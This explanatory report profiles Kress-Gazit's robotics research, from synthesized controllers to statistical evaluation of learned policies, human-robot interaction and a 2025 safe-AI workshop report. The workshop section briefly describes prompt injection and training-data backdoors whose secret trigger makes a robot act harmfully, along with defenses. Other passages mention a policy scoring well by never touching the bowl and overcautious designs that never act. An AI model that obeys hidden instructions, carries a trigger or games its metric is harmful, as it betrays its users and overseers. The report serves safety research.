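None of the 24 failures is listed as a mistake in the synthesized controller, the part the proof covers. One weak magnet or misread object could make the whole task fail, because the planner assumed that every component was reliable. Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman write in *Synthesis for Robots* (2018) that a correctness guarantee "does not mean that a robot will never fail".

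The demonstrations show that a controller synthesized from a few sentences can run a complicated physical machine from start to finish. They provide little evidence of how often it would work in an unprepared place, such as a garage. The team had limited the robot to four types of surroundings, marked the targets with colors, and worked out by hand how to change from each shape to another. Laursen notes that these restrictions made success more likely. Mauro Dragone, a roboticist at Heriot-Watt University, told him that the next test should be "in an actually challenging, and not structured and previously engineered, environment".

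In related work, Tosun, Daudelin and colleagues let the robot change its surroundings as well as its body when that would make a task possible, and they tested this in two hardware experiments (*Perception-Informed Autonomous Environment Augmentation With Modular Robots*, 2017). Laursen mentions that the robots moved objects and built ramps.

### Swarms and soft robots

The 2009 method gave each robot its own formula, which becomes unwieldy for a swarm of dozens. Ji Chen, Salar Moarref and Kress-Gazit published a paper on verifiable swarm control in 2018, and DARPA and the NSF both funded the group's swarm research. In the swarm examples that Meng and colleagues use, which build on Moarref's work, a proposition is true when part of the swarm is in a given region, so several can be true at once if the swarm splits between rooms. The size of the formula then depends on the number of regions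 rather than the number of robots, but the user can't give orders to a particular robot.

With soft robots, the difficulty is in the controllers that carry out each move. A flexible body can bend almost anywhere, so an engineer can't describe its position with a short list of joint angles. Kress-Gazit worked on this with Robert Shepherd, who builds soft robots at Cornell, and with her PhD student Scott Hamill, who studied how to generate gaits and controllers for soft robots that walk. One of the group's NSF grants funded work on placing sensors to make this control more reliable. Another student, Himani Sinhmar, worked on microscopic sheets that fold themselves into a continuous range of three-dimensional shapes, as part of an NSF project on connecting soft robots to biological systems.

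## Trials of learned robots and public views on safe AI

A learned policy is a robot controller trained from data. It doesn't come with the specification or the finite model that Kress-Gazit's synthesis method needs. In the usual approach, behavior cloning, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, and training adjusts a neural network until the robot's movements match the person's. Demonstrations of shirt folding, for example, show many folded shirts but don't define when a shirt counts as folded.

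An engineer could write the definition afterwards, but would then have to prove that the network meets it whatever its cameras show. The Nemo specification had only 48 combinations of values, while the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the carmaker's research company, trains policies that take in six camera images at a time, each with about 150,000 color values. The proof would also need a model of which images can occur and how cloth moves when a gripper pulls it. Any model accurate enough to be useful would be far too large to search the way the Penn algorithm does.

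The remaining option is to run the robot and count its failures. In 2024, Kress-Gazit and seven researchers at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) argued that the field was doing this badly. She was by then affiliated with TRI as well as Cornell.

### Telling whether one policy is better than another

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) object that papers on robot learning usually report little beyond a success rate. Readers often can't tell how many times the robot tried, how it failed, or what counted as success. Three of the authors once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, pause with the empty cup, put it on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success.

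Their main example compares two policies for folding a T-shirt with two robot arms. The team ran each policy 25 times, five from each of five starting conditions, which they matched by eye. One policy succeeded 18 times (72%) and the other 20 times (80%).

This 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. One policy failed 7 times and the other 5, and if they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 74% of the time. All 12 failures came from the same two starting conditions. In those conditions, one policy succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and the other in 5 of 10, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time.

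The starting conditions mattered much more than the choice of policy. Both policies always succeeded from the three easy starts, so a team that tested one policy mostly on easy starts and the other mostly on hard ones could have wrongly concluded that one was far better.

After the lab was reorganized, the team ran the 72% policy eight more times, twice on each of four of the old starting conditions, and it failed every time. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 runs on those four conditions, including all ten runs on two of them. If nothing relevant had changed, the chance of all 13 successes falling among the earlier runs would be about 0.2%. Eight runs were therefore enough to detect a collapse, although 25 runs per policy were far too few to detect a small difference.

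Kress-Gazit and her co-authors suspect a distribution shift, meaning that conditions no longer matched those in the training data, but they don't identify what changed. The shirt policy depended on something about the lab that nobody had written down, whereas a synthesized controller has a written environment assumption that a program can check for violations.

A single success rate can also hide what a policy does well. In another task, two arms pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. The person running the trials filled in a checklist, or rubric, for each run:

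| Policy | Flipped the pancake | Then picked it up | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| B | 16 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| C | 23 of 23 | 5 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Policy C flipped the pancake every time, but its overall success rate was only 17%. The success rate alone doesn't show that nearly all of its trouble was in lifting the pancake afterwards, which is the step its developers need to improve.

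The team started by assuming that every possible success rate was equally likely for policies A and B, then used the results to estimate how likely each rate was. They estimated an 11% probability that B is actually the better policy. With ten times as many runs and the same success percentages, it would be clear that A is better, so the team wants papers to give the number of runs as well as the percentage.

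They also recommend that researchers define success before testing and alternate between policies without telling the evaluator which one is running. The evaluator shouldn't be the person who gave the demonstrations, because they know how to set up the scene so that the robot succeeds. These practices are not unusual in medicine or psychology.

### Scoring a run with signal temporal logic

Because filling in rubrics takes a person's time, the 2024 paper proposes signal temporal logic (STL) for checks that a computer can make from recorded data. STL works with measured quantities, whereas the Penn method needed true-or-false sensor readings. STL operators can also have time limits, so an engineer can require an arm to pick up a dropped spatula within 10 seconds instead of just "eventually".

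STL also gives each run a score, called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfied the formula and negative if it broke it. For the formulas used here, four rules are enough:

- The score of "x > c" at any moment is x − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "A or B" gets the higher of the two scores.
- "Always" gets the lowest score over the whole run.

In the paper's example, a robot arm pushes a bowl of fake fruit across a table, and the team would prefer that it not touch the table while pushing. A sensor on the arm reads about 20 when it touches nothing and more than 500 when it touches something. With z as the height of the arm's tip above the table, the formula is

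□((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25)).

Whenever the contact reading exceeds 100, the height z of the tip must exceed 0.25. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the score at each moment is the larger of 100 − contact and z − 0.25. If the robot never touches anything and the sensor stays at 20, the score is 100 − 20 = 80. If the sensor reads 500 while the tip is at 0.22, the two values are −400 and −0.03, so the score is −0.03 and the run breaks the rule by a small margin.

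The score mixes units. The 80 is in contact-sensor units, while the −0.03 is in units of height, presumably meters. A run that scores 80 isn't thousands of times safer than one that scores 0.03, and recalibrating the sensor could turn the 80 into 800 even if the robot behaved identically. The sign still shows whether the run obeyed the rule, and scores in the same unit can be compared. Kress-Gazit and her co-authors point out that their scores form two clusters because the two signals have different ranges.

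Runs in which the robot missed the bowl completely also received the top scores. One of the six policies did this nine times. It satisfied the formula by never making contact, the same loophole Conner and colleagues found in synthesized controllers. The 2024 team read the scores alongside a rubric, so they weren't misled. An engineer could also add a second formula, ◇(contact > 100), which requires contact at some point and gives a complete miss a score of −80.

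In this work, researchers use the formula to evaluate runs that have already happened. Unlike synthesis, this gives no guarantee about the next run. It also requires data on everything in the formula, which is easy to get in simulation but often hard with a physical robot, which may have no sensor that can detect whether a shirt is folded.

### Large behavior models

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods on a much larger scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. A large behavior model is a learned policy trained on many tasks at once, the robot counterpart of a large language model. The project page lists Kress-Gazit among seven authors who led the project and made its strategic decisions. *Science Robotics* published the study in 2026, according to RankDBLP. The detailed results below are from the July 2025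 preprint.

The team wanted to know whether training on many tasks helps. They trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Toyota had collected 545 of those hours, and the rest came from public datasets. The model takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's arms and a written instruction. It starts with random numbers and removes noise from them step by step until they form a plan for the next 1.6 seconds of movement. The robot carries out the first half of the plan, and then the model makes a new one.

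For most comparisons, the team finetuned the large model, meaning they trained it further on one task, and compared it with a policy of the same design trained from scratch on that task alone. They ran each policy 50 times per physical task and condition and about 200 times per simulated one. The runs totaled 1,800 physical and more than 47,000 simulated, and the team repeats these figures in its April 2026 data release. Evaluators didn't know which policy was running, and they used a camera overlay to put objects back in the same places.

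Overall, the finetuned models did better than the single-task policies, both in simulation and on physical robots. Their advantage was largest when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks from the training data, the finetuned model was clearly better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 when the team changed things like lighting, colors and camera positions. This is encouraging after the shirt-folding collapse, although the team chose which changes to test and success rates still fell on most tasks.

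The finetuned models also needed less data for a new task. On the physical task of setting a breakfast table, the single-task policy never succeeded, even when trained on all 229 demonstrations. A large model finetuned on about 34 of them (15%) got significantly further through the task. Barreiros and colleagues estimate that large models need three to five times less data to match a policy trained from scratch.

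Without finetuning, the large model did not outperform the single-task policies in any of the eight comparisons on physical robots, and it did worse in three. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the finetuned model succeeded only about a third of the time, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. After the trials, the team found that a coding error had incorrectly scaled some of the training data. They didn't repeat the expensive physical trials, but a smaller simulated test suggested that the error made little difference under normal conditions and had hurt the large model when conditions changed. If so, the main comparison understates the large model's advantage.

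The absolute success rates are little guide to whether such a robot is ready for a kitchen, because the team deliberately chose tasks hard enough that the robot would succeed about half the time. They also didn't retrain each model several times to see how much the results depend on luck in training. Even with 50 runs, the margin of uncertainty typically spans 20 to 30 percentage points. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers, which often use fewer runs, may be measuring noise.

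Showing that a policy is safe takes even more trials. If a policy succeeded in all 50 of its runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, so a household robot that drops a knife once in 20 attempts on average could pass the test. Even that limit applies only to conditions like those tested.

### Robots that work with people

Proofs and trials are both harder when people are involved, because people react to the robot. In 2021 Kress-Gazit and 14 co-authors discussed this problem in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. One co-author was Guy Hoffman, a Cornell researcher who studies how people and robots work together. In 2019 he, Kress-Gazit and Alap Kshirsagar had used STL to specify how a robot should hand an object to a person.

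In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues call it "unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system". They still want engineers to write formal models, partly because this makes engineers state their assumptions about the person, the robot and the setting. Engineers can then see where a guarantee stops applying and design the robot to fail gently beyond that point.

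They describe four ways to gain confidence in a robot: synthesis, verification, monitoring while it runs, and testing. Synthesis is the most exhaustive but needs the most simplified model. Testing can handle the most realistic systems but guarantees nothing. Monitoring doesn't change the controller, but it can detect a violation and switch the robot to a safe mode. They conclude that engineers need a combination, which fits Kress-Gazit's later move into trials.

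Much of the article explains why good behavior around people is hard to specify. A driverless car should obviously avoid collisions, but the safest way to do so when joining a busy highway is to wait until no other cars are near, which could take all day. A rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright without doing so much of the work that the patient gets no exercise. People also cut corners as they get used to a machine, so initially correct assumptions about a user may become false within weeks.

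The 2021 paper also raises the question of what should count as a failure, since a robot intruding on someone's space is less serious than it dropping a heavy object that it and a person are carrying together. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on how people react to failures. Its co-authors include Kress-Gazit, Hoffman and four members of the large behavior model team.

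They showed people videos of a robot picking things up and putting them down, with three kinds of failure taken from the psychology of human error. A slip is a good plan carried out badly, a lapse is a forgotten step, and a mistake is a bad plan carried out as intended. After each video, participants bet either on the robot's success or on a fair coin, and a lost bet cost them $2 of their pay. Someone who bets on the robot presumably thinks it will succeed more than half the time. The bet is better evidence of that belief than a questionnaire, though it doesn't show how far above half the person's estimate is.

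Mistakes damaged the robot's perceived reliability least. A success right after a failure had the same effect as a success with no failure before it, and participants went back to seeing the robot as reliable if it eventually succeeded, whatever the type of failure. This helps companies that want people to accept their robots, but it is a bit worrying for safety, because a robot that succeeds 30% of the time will fairly often succeed right after a failure, and one success is weak evidence that the robot has improved.

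A May 2026 project by Kress-Gazit and Hoffman also concerns failures in human-robot collaboration. It may be part of the latest phase of Toyota's University Research Program, which began in 2026 and includes Cornell. In *Advancing Collaborative Research*, Toyota's announcement of that phase, Tsui explains that a university researcher and a TRI researcher jointly lead each of its 69 projects. The announcement describes only a few of them, none at Cornell.

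### Statements on safe AI

On February 26, 2025, Kress-Gazit was one of four discussion leads at a workshop on safe AI at the University of Pennsylvania. The participants included researchers with grants from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a National Science Foundation program run with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. She and the other leads wrote the workshop's June 2025 report with the organizer, Rajeev Alur. Its positions are therefore joint, and many summarize what participants said.

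Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Science of Safe AI*, group the participants' definitions of safety under three headings:

- **System states:** the system stays out of bad situations. This can be as concrete as a drone never hitting the ceiling or as vague as "avoiding harm".
- **Adversaries:** the system withstands deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- **People:** the system can explain what it will do, why, and where its limits are. A system can be safe in the other two senses and still seem unsafe to the people around it.

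Most of Kress-Gazit's own work concerns system states, while the betting study concerns people. The report also classifies a model as unsafe, under the heading of people, if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. This standard is demanding, but it is sensible if the wrong reasons will eventually lead to wrong predictions, as might happen with a shirt-folding policy that relies on the layout of the lab.

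The participants agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a lab but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs assistance. A robot's specification therefore can't simply be reused when the robot moves somewhere else. Scale also matters, since one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars that all make the same bad decision.

Alur and colleagues write that verification "suffers from serious scalability challenges" and often can't handle requirements about meaning, which rarely have a mathematical form. But researchers have verified properties of some neural networks, including a family designed to prevent midair collisions between drones and other aircraft. Probabilistic guarantees are more practical for complicated systems, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may be false. Some participants worried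 that planning for an exaggerated worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe, like the car that won't join the highway.

The report's later pages are about attacks, such as hiding instructions in what an AI model reads, or tampering with its training data so that a secret signal makes a robot do something harmful. Alur and colleagues considered such data tampering understudied for robots and for AI systems that use software tools. Possible defenses include searching for failures before an attacker does, training the model on attacks, and building it into a larger system that limits the damage it can do. Alur and colleagues considered formal bounds on a network's behavior attractive but hard to achieve for large language models. Research on how networks work internally could help defenders, but it could also show attackers which part of a model to target.

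They also argue that AI companies give safety lower priority because it is hard to profit from, and that governments should therefore fund academic safety research. The argument is reasonable, although academics who depend on such funding have an obvious interest in making it.

The best source for Kress-Gazit's own view is the talk she gave at Princeton nine days after the workshop. In the abstract, she says she will discuss the promise and challenges of formal methods and "the synergies I see with data-driven approaches". She doesn't list them there, but her papers suggest two: using STL to grade learned policies, and formally checking robot skills that a language model proposes. None of these articles or talk abstracts contains a statement of her own on catastrophic AI risk or regulation.
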